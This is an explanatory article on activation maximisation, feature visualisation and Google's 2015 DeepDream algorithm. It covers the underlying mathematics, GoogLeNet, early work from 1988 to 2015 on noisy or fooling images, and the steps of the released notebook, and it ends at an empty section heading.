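# DeepDream and Feature Visualisation: Images and Video Made by Amplifying Neural Network Features, and What They Reveal About Vision Models

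## How a picture can be optimised against a trained image classifier

DeepDream and feature visualisation both use activation maximisation, a technique that alters an image step by step so that a chosen part of a trained neural network responds to it more strongly. The network itself doesn't change. In feature visualisation, a researcher takes the finished image as evidence of what that part of the network responds to. DeepDream, a method from 2015, usually starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen stage of the network already detects in it, with surreal results. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare activation maximisation to how neuroscientists study a brain cell by looking for its "preferred stimuli", the ones that make it fire most.

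### Inside a convolutional classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The numbers are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so a colour picture 224 pixels square is represented by 150,528 numbers. The network's layers compute the scores from these numbers, and in a convolutional network, filters do most of the computation in those layers.

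A filter is a small block of adjustable numbers called weights. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a filter 5 by 5 pixels and 3 colours deep, applied to an image of 32 by 32 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath, adds up the products and adds another learned number, the bias, to get a single number. Sliding the filter to every position where it fits gives a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, and six different filters give six such grids.

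Each number in a grid is the output of one neuron, and its value for a given image is the neuron's activation. The whole grid, which holds one filter's responses at every position, is a channel. A "unit" is any element whose response one can measure, here a neuron or a channel. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which patch of the image feeds them. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe a first layer of 290,400 neurons that needs 34,944 weights and biases with sharing, but would need about 106 million if each neuron had its own. Sharing also means that a channel responds to the same feature everywhere, so a filter for horizontal edges detects them in the corner of a photograph as well as in the middle.

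The filter's output goes through a simple function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Occasional pooling layers shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer's filters slide over the previous layer's channels instead of over pixels. A neuron's receptive field, the patch of the original picture that can affect it, grows with each layer. First-layer filters often pick out edges at some angle or contrasts between opposing colours, according to Li and colleagues, while deeper ones tend to pick out larger structures such as eyes and letters.

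The last layer produces one raw score per category, the logit. A final formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes.

### ImageNet and GoogLeNet

Networks learn their weights by training on labelled photographs, which for most of the networks discussed here come from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The annual competition used a smaller set, with 1,000 categories and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images. Each image has a single label, even if it shows other things too. Dogs are heavily over-represented. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and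 120 of the 1,000 categories are now dog breeds.

GoogLeNet, also known as Inception or InceptionV1, won the classification contest in 2014 and became the standard network for feature visualisation. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers, counting only those with weights, and takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side, along with a pooling branch, and stacks the resulting channels together. Module 4a, for example, outputs 512 channels: 192 from its 1×1 filters, 208 from the 3×3, 48 from the 5×5 and 64 from the pooling branch.

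| Module | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| 4a, 4b, 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

These labels are common in writing about the images, often with a prefix. For example, "mixed4a, unit 11" means one channel in the output of module 4a. The nine modules have 5,488 channels and about 1.2 million neurons in total. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has a picture for each of these channels.

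The winning GoogLeNet entry had a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that for about one photograph in fifteen the right label was missing from the five highest-scoring guesses. That entry averaged seven networks over 144 croppings of each photograph. Researchers visualise a single network, which had an error of 10.07% when given a single crop. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a trained human's error as about 5%. GoogLeNet is now an old design, and Li and colleagues tell their students that transformers, a different kind of network, have taken over vision since 2021.

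### Moving the pixels instead of the weights

Training and activation maximisation run the same machinery on different numbers. During training the network scores a photograph, and a formula, the loss, measures how far the scores are from the correct label. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers to find the gradient of the loss: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

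θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size. GoogLeNet has roughly 6.8 million weights to adjust in this way, going by the layer counts that Szegedy and colleagues list.

Backpropagation can also carry on past the weights, all the way down to the pixels, and it can start from the activation a of any unit instead of from the loss. The outcome, ∂a/∂x, has one number for every colour value of every pixel. It therefore has the same shape as the image x, and one can simply add a fraction of it to the image:

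x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The minus sign has become a plus because the aim is now to increase the objective, hence the name gradient ascent. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain that their procedure uses backpropagation, as training does, but holds the weights at their trained values and optimises the input image. The procedure does not require a convolutional network. The only condition, stated explicitly in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is that one can compute the gradients.

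The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) lays the procedure out in steps, which in practice amount to a short loop:

1. Start with an image x, often one of random pixel values.
2. Run it forward through the network and read off the activation a of the chosen unit.
3. Run backpropagation from a down to the pixels to get ∂a/∂x.
4. Add η times that gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image, and stop after a set number of rounds.

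A made-up unit with only two input pixels shows the arithmetic. Its activation is a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), which equals 2 − 1 = 1 at the starting image x = (1, 1). The activation rises by 2 for each unit increase in x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit increase in x₂, so the gradient is (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the new image is (1 + 0.2, 1 − 0.1) = (1.2, 0.9), and its activation is 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5. The first pixel is now brighter and the second darker, so the picture looks slightly more like the unit's weights.

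Another step gives (1.4, 0.8) and an activation of 2, and after ten steps the image is (3, 0) with an activation of 6. The formula puts no limit on this growth, but real pixels have a darkest and a brightest value, so practical code has to keep them within that range. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial with a minimal working version, performs the update in one line, `img = img + gradients*step_size`, and in the next line clips every value to the range from −1 to 1. It also rescales the gradient before each step so that the size of the step does not depend on how steep the slope is.

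In the toy example, optimisation gets stuck if it starts at x = (0, 1). The weighted sum there is −1, so ReLU outputs zero, and a tiny change to either pixel leaves the output at zero. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) and the image never changes, although a much better image exists not far away. Targets that sum many neurons get stuck less easily, since one neuron above zero is usually enough to give a nonzero gradient.

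In the toy example, the gradient stays at (2, −1) while the unit is active, but in a deep network it changes with every step, because altering the image switches some neurons on and others off in all the layers below the target. Step 3 of the loop therefore has to run again each time. At best, the process ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, and different starting images can lead to different maxima. Without added constraints, the procedure also tends to produce noisy pictures.

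### Choosing what to maximise

The letter a in the update can stand for more than one neuron's output. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes five targets. In the table, a(i, j, z) is the activation at row i and column j of channel z in some layer.

| Target | Quantity to increase | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a(i, j, z) | What does this filter respond to at this one position? |
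| A channel | sum or mean of a(i, j, z) over all positions | What does this filter respond to anywhere? |
| A whole layer | sum of a(i, j, z)² over positions and channels | What does this layer already detect in the image? (DeepDream) |
| A class logit | S_c | What counts as evidence for this class? |
| A class probability | P_c | What makes this class more likely than all the others? |

Researchers studying the inside of a network usually optimise for a channel, as Olah and colleagues did for most of their images. Individual neurons are a finer-grained target, but there are too many to look through, and those in the same channel share a filter anyway. A single neuron in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so optimising for it leaves the rest unchanged. Optimising for a channel strengthens the same pattern at every position, so the pattern fills the picture.

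The optimisation can also be reversed to look for an image that lowers a unit's activation as far as possible, provided the activation is measured before ReLU removes negative values. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows this for unit 484 in layer mixed4d of GoogLeNet. Wheels raise the unit's activation most, while the image that lowers it most contains something like eyes, which have no obvious connection to wheels.

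Maximising a class's logit usually gives a better image than maximising its probability. The standard explanation is that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network has three classes, each with a logit of 3 and therefore a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 5 increases that class's probability to about 0.79, and lowering the other two to 1 instead gives exactly the same probability. Gradient ascent on a probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, of which an ImageNet network has 999, without adding anything that resembles the target class. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for this reason. They also tried probabilities, and found that the results "were not visually prominent".

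ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, although photographs of the two look much the same to most people. An image with a high husky logit should show a husky, but one with a high husky probability also has to rule out the Eskimo dog, which may mean suppressing most of the features the two breeds share. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found something similar with a different technique, which marks the pixels of a real photograph that count for or against a class. For similar classes, such as two dog breeds, the maps looked very similar when computed from the logits but rather different when computed from the probabilities.

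Olah and colleagues agree that logits work better but are less sure why. They suggest that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. This is plausible because when a class starts at a probability near one in a thousand, a sizeable change in its logit barely moves the probability, so the slope is almost flat. The usual remedy is a mathematically equivalent formulation that uses logarithms. They tried it, and it seemed to work no better than raw probabilities. This is some evidence against the flat-slope explanation, but they are describing their experience and report no controlled comparison.

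### Dataset examples

An older way to find out what a unit responds to involves no optimisation. Researchers run a large collection of real photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the highest-scoring ones, which are called the unit's dataset examples. Mathematically, the problem is still to find the image that maximises the activation a, but the search covers a fixed set of photographs instead of every possible arrangement of pixels.

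Searching real photographs for ones that activate a unit never returns noise, and it returns many examples at once, including some that activate the unit only moderately. But objects in photographs often appear together, which can make it hard to tell which of them the unit responds to. *Learned Features* describes a hypothetical channel whose top examples all show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel might respond to the dog, to the ball or only to the two together, and more photographs of the same kind would not show which. An optimised image could, at least in principle, because gradient ascent changes only what affects the activation and so would not add a ball that made no difference to it.

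Optimisation has the opposite weakness. It tends to return one extreme image, which may show only part of what the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues give the example of unit 143 in layer mixed4a, whose optimised image has two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a photograph of a spoon that was close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the unit.

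## First attempts and the problem of noise (1988 to early 2015)

### Lewis's creation by refinement

The idea of changing a network's input by gradient steps dates from the 1980s, and one of its earliest uses was to write tunes. Lewis (1988), in *Creation By Refinement*, trained a small network to judge five-note melodies and then used it to compose new ones. The training data were thirty hand-written melodies, each labelled as well formed or not. Well-formed melodies moved mostly by small steps, thirds and fifths, without too much leaping or repetition. The network had 35 inputs, seven for each note, followed by hidden layers of 105 and 35 units and a single output for the judgement.

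To compose a melody, Lewis set a target output for the network, started with random inputs, and adjusted them by gradient descent until the network's output matched the target. This works for any network that learns by gradient descent, because an input acts like a weight on a constant signal. The new melodies moved by steps and triads, like the good examples, but didn't follow the usual practice of starting and ending on the same note. Lewis conceded that a conventional program could have done as well.

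The same paper describes, on a toy problem, a difficulty that reappeared at full scale in 2014. Lewis trained a network on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The output was close to "true" at (0, 1) and (1, 0), as it should be, but also along the whole line between them, including at (0.5, 0.5), a point that never occurred in training. Gradient descent could stop anywhere on that line. Lewis's remedy was to add counterexamples, training the network to output 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and, more generally, adding every bad creation to the training set and retraining.

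Lewis (1991), in *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm*, moved on to pictures. One network, with 50 inputs for the curvature along a line, produced doodles that were neither too straight nor too jumbled. Another learned from 64-by-64-pixel images of a single, randomly placed circle and produced an irregular texture. Its hand-built first stage already detected circles. Lewis called the results so far "unimpressive".

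### Activation maximisation in 2009

Lewis optimised for a network's final verdict. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what the units in the middle of a network compute, and gave the technique the name activation maximisation. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues credits them with introducing it. Their objective was

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

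where h is the unit's activation and ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They set ρ to the average norm of the training images, and rescaled the image to that norm after every gradient step. Without the constraint, a first-layer unit's activation could grow without limit, as in the earlier two-pixel example. With it, the best image is proportional to the unit's own weights.

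They tested two kinds of network that learned from images without labels. In a deep belief net, each layer learns a statistical model of the layer below. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore a corrupted copy of its input. The training images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12 pixels.

On the digits, some third-layer units produced shapes that looked roughly like digits. On the natural patches, second-layer units in the deep belief net produced gratings, and some units in the autoencoder produced corners. Erhan and colleagues also tried generating images from the deep belief net with one unit switched on. On the digits, the average of these samples almost always had the shape of a digit, whereas activation maximisation produced something more like parts of images. They thought the parts might more accurately show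 what a single unit does.

Erhan and colleagues were most surprised by how little the starting point mattered. They ran the optimisation from nine random images per unit, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true when they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20 pixels. They suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple, though they hoped that convolutional networks would cope with larger images.

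### Class images with an L2 penalty

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman took up the method in 2013 with a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It resembled AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest, and had a top-5 error of 17.7%. Since this network had learned from labels, they knew which output neuron stood for which class. For a class c they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖₂²

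where S_c is the logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty, known as L2, is the sum of the squared pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which for their network meant the average training photograph, and added that average back at the end.

The penalty also keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. For example, subtracting x₁² + x₂² from the two-pixel activation 2x₁ − x₂ puts the maximum at (1, −0.5), where any further increase in activation would be smaller than the increase in the penalty.

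The pictures were partly readable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles among the recognisable features, and note that parts such as a fox's ears recur throughout an image. An L2 penalty does nothing to prevent this repetition or noise, because it depends only on the sum of the squared pixel values, which stays the same even if all the pixels of a photograph are shuffled.

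### Inverting a photograph's activations

A penalty that does depend on how the pixels are arranged came from a related problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, fed a photograph into a network, recorded all the activations in one layer, and then searched for an image that reproduces them, starting from random noise. This is inversion. Maximisation pushes one number as high as possible and has no correct answer to compare with. Inversion has to match thousands of numbers at once, and the original photograph is there for comparison. The idea was not new: they cite a paper on inverting networks by backpropagation from 1986, two years before Lewis's melodies. Their objective, leaving out some scaling, is to minimise

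‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α Σ|x|⁶ + λ_V R(x)

Here Φ(x) stands for the layer's activations for image x, and Φ₀ for those of the photograph. The middle term keeps pixel values within a normal range. R is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ_{i,j} [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^{β/2}

The exponent β determines how heavily large jumps count. A row of four pixels is enough to compare it with L2:

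| Row of pixels | L2 penalty | Total variation, β = 1 | Total variation, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 (fine stripes) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (sharp edge) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 (gradual ramp) | 1.56 | 1 | 0.33 |

L2 penalises the stripes and the edge equally, while total variation penalises the stripes three times as much. With β = 1, total variation penalises a sharp edge no more than a ramp, which should suit photographs, but this setting left isolated spikes in the reconstructions at the positions where the network's layers sample the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi removed the spikes by using β = 2, but this made the picture look washed out.

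They inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. They measured the error as the mismatch in activations divided by the average distance between the activations of two different photographs, and it rarely exceeded 20%. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph but blurrier in deeper layers. Those from the last layers were rearrangements of its parts, such as several flamingos of different sizes in place of one.

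At the last layer, reducing the weight of the total variation penalty from 50 to 0.5 lowered the average error from 8.5% to 5.3%. But when Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered the weight considerably, the accurate matches barely resembled natural images. A close match in activations therefore does not guarantee a realistic picture, and much of the realism in their better-looking reconstructions depended on the penalty. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) replaced the hand-written penalty with a second network trained to turn activations back into photographs, an early example of the learned priors that later became important.

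### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

This is partly because classifiers respond strongly to patterns that people can hardly see. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network change its label completely, for instance from lion to library. Such altered photographs are called adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that they arise because the networks behave almost linearly over small distances and have very many inputs.

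The number of inputs matters because the effects of tiny changes to each one can add up. Suppose the gradient has the same size g for each of an image's 150,528 colour values, and only its sign varies. Shifting every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the activation increases it by 150,528 × εg. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel out, and the activation typically changes by about 388 × εg, where 388 is the square root of 150,528. Both patterns may look like faint static to a person, but the first is hundreds of times more effective.

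An adversarial example is made by following a gradient to alter a photograph, stopping while the change is barely visible. Activation maximisation follows the same kind of gradient for much longer, so structured high-frequency noise builds up until it dominates the picture. Training does little to discourage this because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

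The architecture also puts fine patterns into the gradient. Many networks contain strided convolutions, in which the filter moves more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, adjacent positions overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel feeds two neurons and the others feed only one. If all the filter's weights are 1, the gradient of the summed activations along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions the values are 1, 2 and 4, arranged in a fine checkerboard, and every step of gradient ascent adds some of this pattern to the image.

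Max pooling has a similar effect. In the formulas given by Simonyan and colleagues, backpropagation sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value in each neighbourhood. In 2017, Olah and colleagues thought strided convolutions and pooling were an important part of the problem, but said they did not fully understand it.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, proposed another cause of the noise. In the first layer, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five finest. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both. Backpropagation multiplies by these weights too, so it would amplify fine detail in the gradient. This was a tentative hypothesis, which they did not test.

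### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

A search without gradients should avoid noise if noise is only a by-product of gradients. Nguyen and colleagues included such a search in their 2014 experiments on fooling networks. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps, for each class, the image that the network has given the highest probability for that class so far. They call this probability the network's confidence.

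They evolved images in two ways. The first method changed individual pixels, starting from random static. The second changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce patterns with symmetry and repetition. They targeted AlexNet and LeNet, a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits with an error of 0.94%.

| Network | What the algorithm changed | Generations | Median confidence |
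|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of LeNet's high-confidence images looked like handwritten digits. Evolving static was much less successful against AlexNet, but it still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The regular patterns did far better, with a median confidence of 88.11%, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% for real photographs that it classifies correctly.

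Most people could not name the class from these patterns, but the patterns are not arbitrary. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. Many repeat one motif, and removing some of the copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. Some of the patterns also transferred between networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave the same top label to about 64% of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, about one in five transferred.

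They also tried gradient ascent on the class probability, which produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding an L2 penalty made the images easier to recognise but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. More blurring and a smaller step size made some images clearer still, but confidence for many classes never reached 99%.

Lewis had proposed to prevent bad creations by adding them to the training data, and Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar method. They put fooling images into an extra class, retrained the network and evolved new ones. For LeNet, 15 rounds of this made no lasting difference. For AlexNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network may mainly have learned to recognise the style of the formula-based images, because it also assigned to the new class 45 out of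 70 recognisable pictures from a website that uses the same kind of formula.

Their preferred explanation is that a classifier learns only the probability of each label given an image, not how probable the image itself is. The boundaries between classes divide the whole space of possible images, including regions far from any photograph. An image deep inside the "lion" region can get a very high lion probability even if it looks nothing like a lion, just as Lewis's network accepted points between its training examples.

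### Yosinski's toolbox and penalties

In June 2015, Yosinski and colleagues released software that made it easier to compare optimised images with a network's behaviour on real scenes. It showed the activations of every channel in a close variant of AlexNet while a user moved objects in front of a webcam. Alongside the activations, it displayed optimised images for the selected channel and the nine training photographs that activated it most.

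Channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer responded to human, cat and lion faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Channel 2 in the same layer responded most strongly to dog faces, but also to flowers printed on a blanket. The nine photographs that activated it most contained no flowers, but the images optimised to activate it partly showed them.

To make the optimised images readable, Yosinski and colleagues alternated gradient steps with small corrections to the picture:

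x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where r is one or more of four operations.

| Operation | Change to the image | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Multiply every value by slightly less than 1 | A few extreme pixels |
| Gaussian blur | Blur slightly, every few steps | High-frequency patterns |
| Clipping by size | Set the pixels with the smallest values to zero | Faint patterns around the main object |
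| Clipping by contribution | Set the pixels that matter least to the activation to zero | Irrelevant patterns around the main object |

They estimated each pixel's contribution as the absolute value of the pixel times its gradient, summed over the three colour channels. This takes a single backward pass, whereas measuring the contributions directly would mean deleting each of the 51,529 pixels in turn and rerunning the network each time.

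They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. The one they judged best and used for most of their published images had a blur every four steps, a very weak decay of 0.0001 and no clipping, so blurring must have suppressed most of the noise. They reported that one could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. They had picked the settings by eye and many of the examples by hand, so this claim is about the method's best results.

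Many researchers had thought it hopeless to get realistic images out of a classifier, because a network might need only a jaguar's spots to tell it from the other classes, and so might never learn that it has four legs. Yosinski and colleagues argued that earlier penalties may simply have been too weak. Their images of beetles had coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, and since blurring adds no information about beetles, that structure must have come from the network's weights. The images were still far from photographs, and they expected a model trained on natural images to bring out much more than hand-written penalties could. By mid-2015, the evidence suggested that a classifier contains enough information to generate pictures of objects, but only if something else constrains the image.

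## DeepDream: amplifying what a layer already detects (2015)

### From a night-time experiment to public code

DeepDream began as a side project of Alexander Mordvintsev, who joined Google's Zurich office in 2014 and worked on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. According to the historian of science Arthur I. Miller, he studied neural networks in the 20% of his working time that Google let engineers spend on other projects. Kate Vass Galerie's *COLLECTOR’S CHOICE* (2025) dates his first pictures to January 2015. They were low-resolution class images made with AlexNet, with little fine detail.

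The new method dates from around the night of May 18, 2015. Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he woke from a nightmare and at 2 a.m. tried an idea he'd had for a while. He wanted a network to add detail to a photograph, as in super-resolution, which sharpens coarse images. The network added details, "but not the ones I expected". One early image that Bailey reproduces is dated May 16, so the work may have begun earlier.

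The first picture was a computer wallpaper of a beagle and a kitten. In Miller's account, Mordvintsev processed only the part with the kitten and got an animal with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches and dog features all over its body. He posted the results on an internal Google site.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues kept a network's connections fixed and let the image change. Simonyan and colleagues and Mahendran and Vedaldi, the Oxford researchers whose work Mordvintsev was following, had also done this before DeepDream. Miller describes it as the great idea behind DeepDream, but Mordvintsev's change was to the objective. Simonyan and colleagues picked a class to maximise, and Mahendran and Vedaldi picked a set of activations to reproduce. Mordvintsev picked only a layer, and the photograph determined which of the layer's features were amplified.

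One of the images reached Reddit before Google had published anything, with the caption "this image was created by a computer on its own". Vice's *Was this psychedelic image made by man or machine* reported that some users took it for a hoax by a human artist. On June 18, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explained the method in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They named the method after GoogLeNet's Inception architecture. On July 1 they released the code, because programmers and artists had been asking how the pictures were made. They asked people to tag their results #deepdream.

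### The whole-layer objective

The code came as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, under the title *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Caffe is the software library that runs the network. If a_k is the activation of neuron k in the chosen layer, the quantity to increase is

L = ½ Σ_k a_k²

where the sum runs over every position and channel. The derivative of ½a² is a, so the gradient of L at the layer is simply the list of activations. The notebook needs only one line for this, which copies the activations into the place where backpropagation looks for its starting gradient. From there, the chain rule gives the gradient at the pixels:

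∂L/∂x = Σ_k a_k ∂a_k/∂x

Each neuron contributes a change to the image that would raise its own activation, weighted by its current activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 has three times the weight of one with an activation of 1, and a neuron with an activation of 0 contributes nothing.

The notebook's text describes the objective as the L2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This is a slightly different function, but its gradient points in the same direction, and the code rescales every step to a standard size, so the choice doesn't affect the image.

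Squaring matters most when strengthening two neurons requires opposite changes to the same pixels. Suppose a single pixel x feeds two neurons with activations a₁ = ReLU(3 + x) and a₂ = ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0, the activations are 3 and 1. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, the two gradients would cancel and x would not change. With squares, the gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so x increases. A step size of 0.1 moves x to 0.2, which changes the activations to 3.2 and 0.8 and the gradient to 2.4. After four steps, the second activation is zero and only the first neuron contributes to the gradient.

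Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" and used clouds to illustrate the same feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, a step makes it look more like one, the bird features respond more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears.

The photograph therefore affects where things appear. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) notes that features tend to grow from regions that already contain them, not at random. If a layer favours circles and arcs, for instance, they tend to appear around the curve of an eye socket, according to *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018). If the algorithm runs long enough, though, every region turns into something that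 strongly activates the layer, even where there was little resemblance at first.

Small changes can be enough for this. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) shows a photograph of meatballs that DeepDream has turned into dog heads. Up close, the altered picture is full of eyes, scales and insect legs, but from a distance it looks very similar to the original.

### The released algorithm

With its default settings, the notebook runs as follows:

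1. Make a set of four images: the original photograph and three smaller copies, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. These sizes are the octaves.
2. Start with the smallest copy.
3. Shift the image by a random whole number of pixels, up to 32 in either direction, both horizontally and vertically. Pixels that leave at one edge come back in at the opposite edge.
4. Run the image forward as far as the output of module 4c, and backpropagate the activations from there to get the pixel gradient g.
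5. Add 1.5 × g / mean(|g|) to the image.
6. Undo the shift, and clip any colour value that has gone outside the range from 0 to 255.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the image has had ten updates.
8. Subtract the untouched copy of the photograph at this size. What remains is the "detail", meaning everything the network has added.
9. Enlarge the detail to the next size, add it to the photograph at that size, and go back to step 3. Stop after the largest size.

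A full run takes 40 gradient steps. GoogLeNet's normal input is 224 pixels square, but DeepDream can use images of other sizes because convolutional filters work at any size and the computation stops at module 4c, before the final layers that need a fixed size. For an image 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high, the module's output is a grid of about 64 by 36 positions, compared with 14 by 14 for the normal input.

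The random shift in step 3 is the jitter. Strided convolutions and pooling leave a regular grid in the gradient, as the 1, 2, 1, 2 example showed, and without jitter each step would add the same grid to the same pixels. If the image moves by one pixel, the pattern falls on it as 2, 1, 2, 1 instead, and the two patterns average to 1.5 at every pixel. Neighbouring neurons in module 4c respond to patches 16 pixels apart, so shifts of up to 32 pixels in both directions cover every alignment with that grid.

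*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) credits Mordvintsev and colleagues with introducing jitter. Jitter often gives crisp, high-resolution images, but they still have unnatural colours and repeated fragments of objects that don't form a sensible whole.

The division in step 5 keeps the steps the same size on average, like the rescaling in TensorFlow's tutorial. For example, if three colour values have gradients of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.003, the mean absolute gradient is 0.002, so the update multiplies each gradient by 750 and changes the values by 1.5, −0.75 and 2.25. An average change of 1.5 on a scale of 255 is invisible, and even ten steps in the same direction would change the values by only 15 on average. Unlike in the one-pixel example, the steps don't grow as the activations grow, but the strongest features still determine their direction.

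Octaves are there because a filter responds to patterns of roughly one size in pixels. If the code worked only at full size, all the eyes and snouts would come out equally small. A pattern that forms on a reduced copy gets bigger when the code enlarges the detail. For the notebook's own example, a sky photograph of 1,024 by 575 pixels, the sizes work out like this:

| Octave | Size in pixels (about) | Final width of a pattern that starts 100 pixels wide |
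|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 275 |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 196 |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 140 |
| 4 | 1,024 × 575 | 100 |

Later octaves can then add smaller faces inside a large face from the first octave, which gives the pictures their fractal look.

Output from a later version of the program shows how much size matters. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) adapts the method to the Keras library, using a different Inception network and three octaves of 20 steps each. Its objective is a weighted mean of squared activations in four layers. The objective rose from 0.45 to 5.69 during the first octave, then dropped to 1.11 when the program enlarged the image by a factor of 1.4 for the second. It climbed to 8.30 during that octave and dropped to 1.27 at the next enlargement. Patterns that excite the layers at one size evidently excite them much less when enlarged by 40%, although the slight blur from enlargement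 may account for part of the drop.

Carrying only the detail upwards keeps the photograph sharp. If the code enlarged the whole processed image from 373 to 1,024 pixels, the photograph in it would be blurred too. Let b_n be the untouched photograph at octave n, d_n the detail after that octave, and U the enlarging operation. The next octave starts from

x = b_{n+1} + U(d_n)

so only the network's additions go through U. If the photograph has a value of 120 at some pixel and the ascent raises it to 140, the detail there is +20. At the next size the photograph, now with finer structure, may have a value of 117 at the corresponding point, and the ascent starts from 137.

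### Choosing a layer and adding a guide

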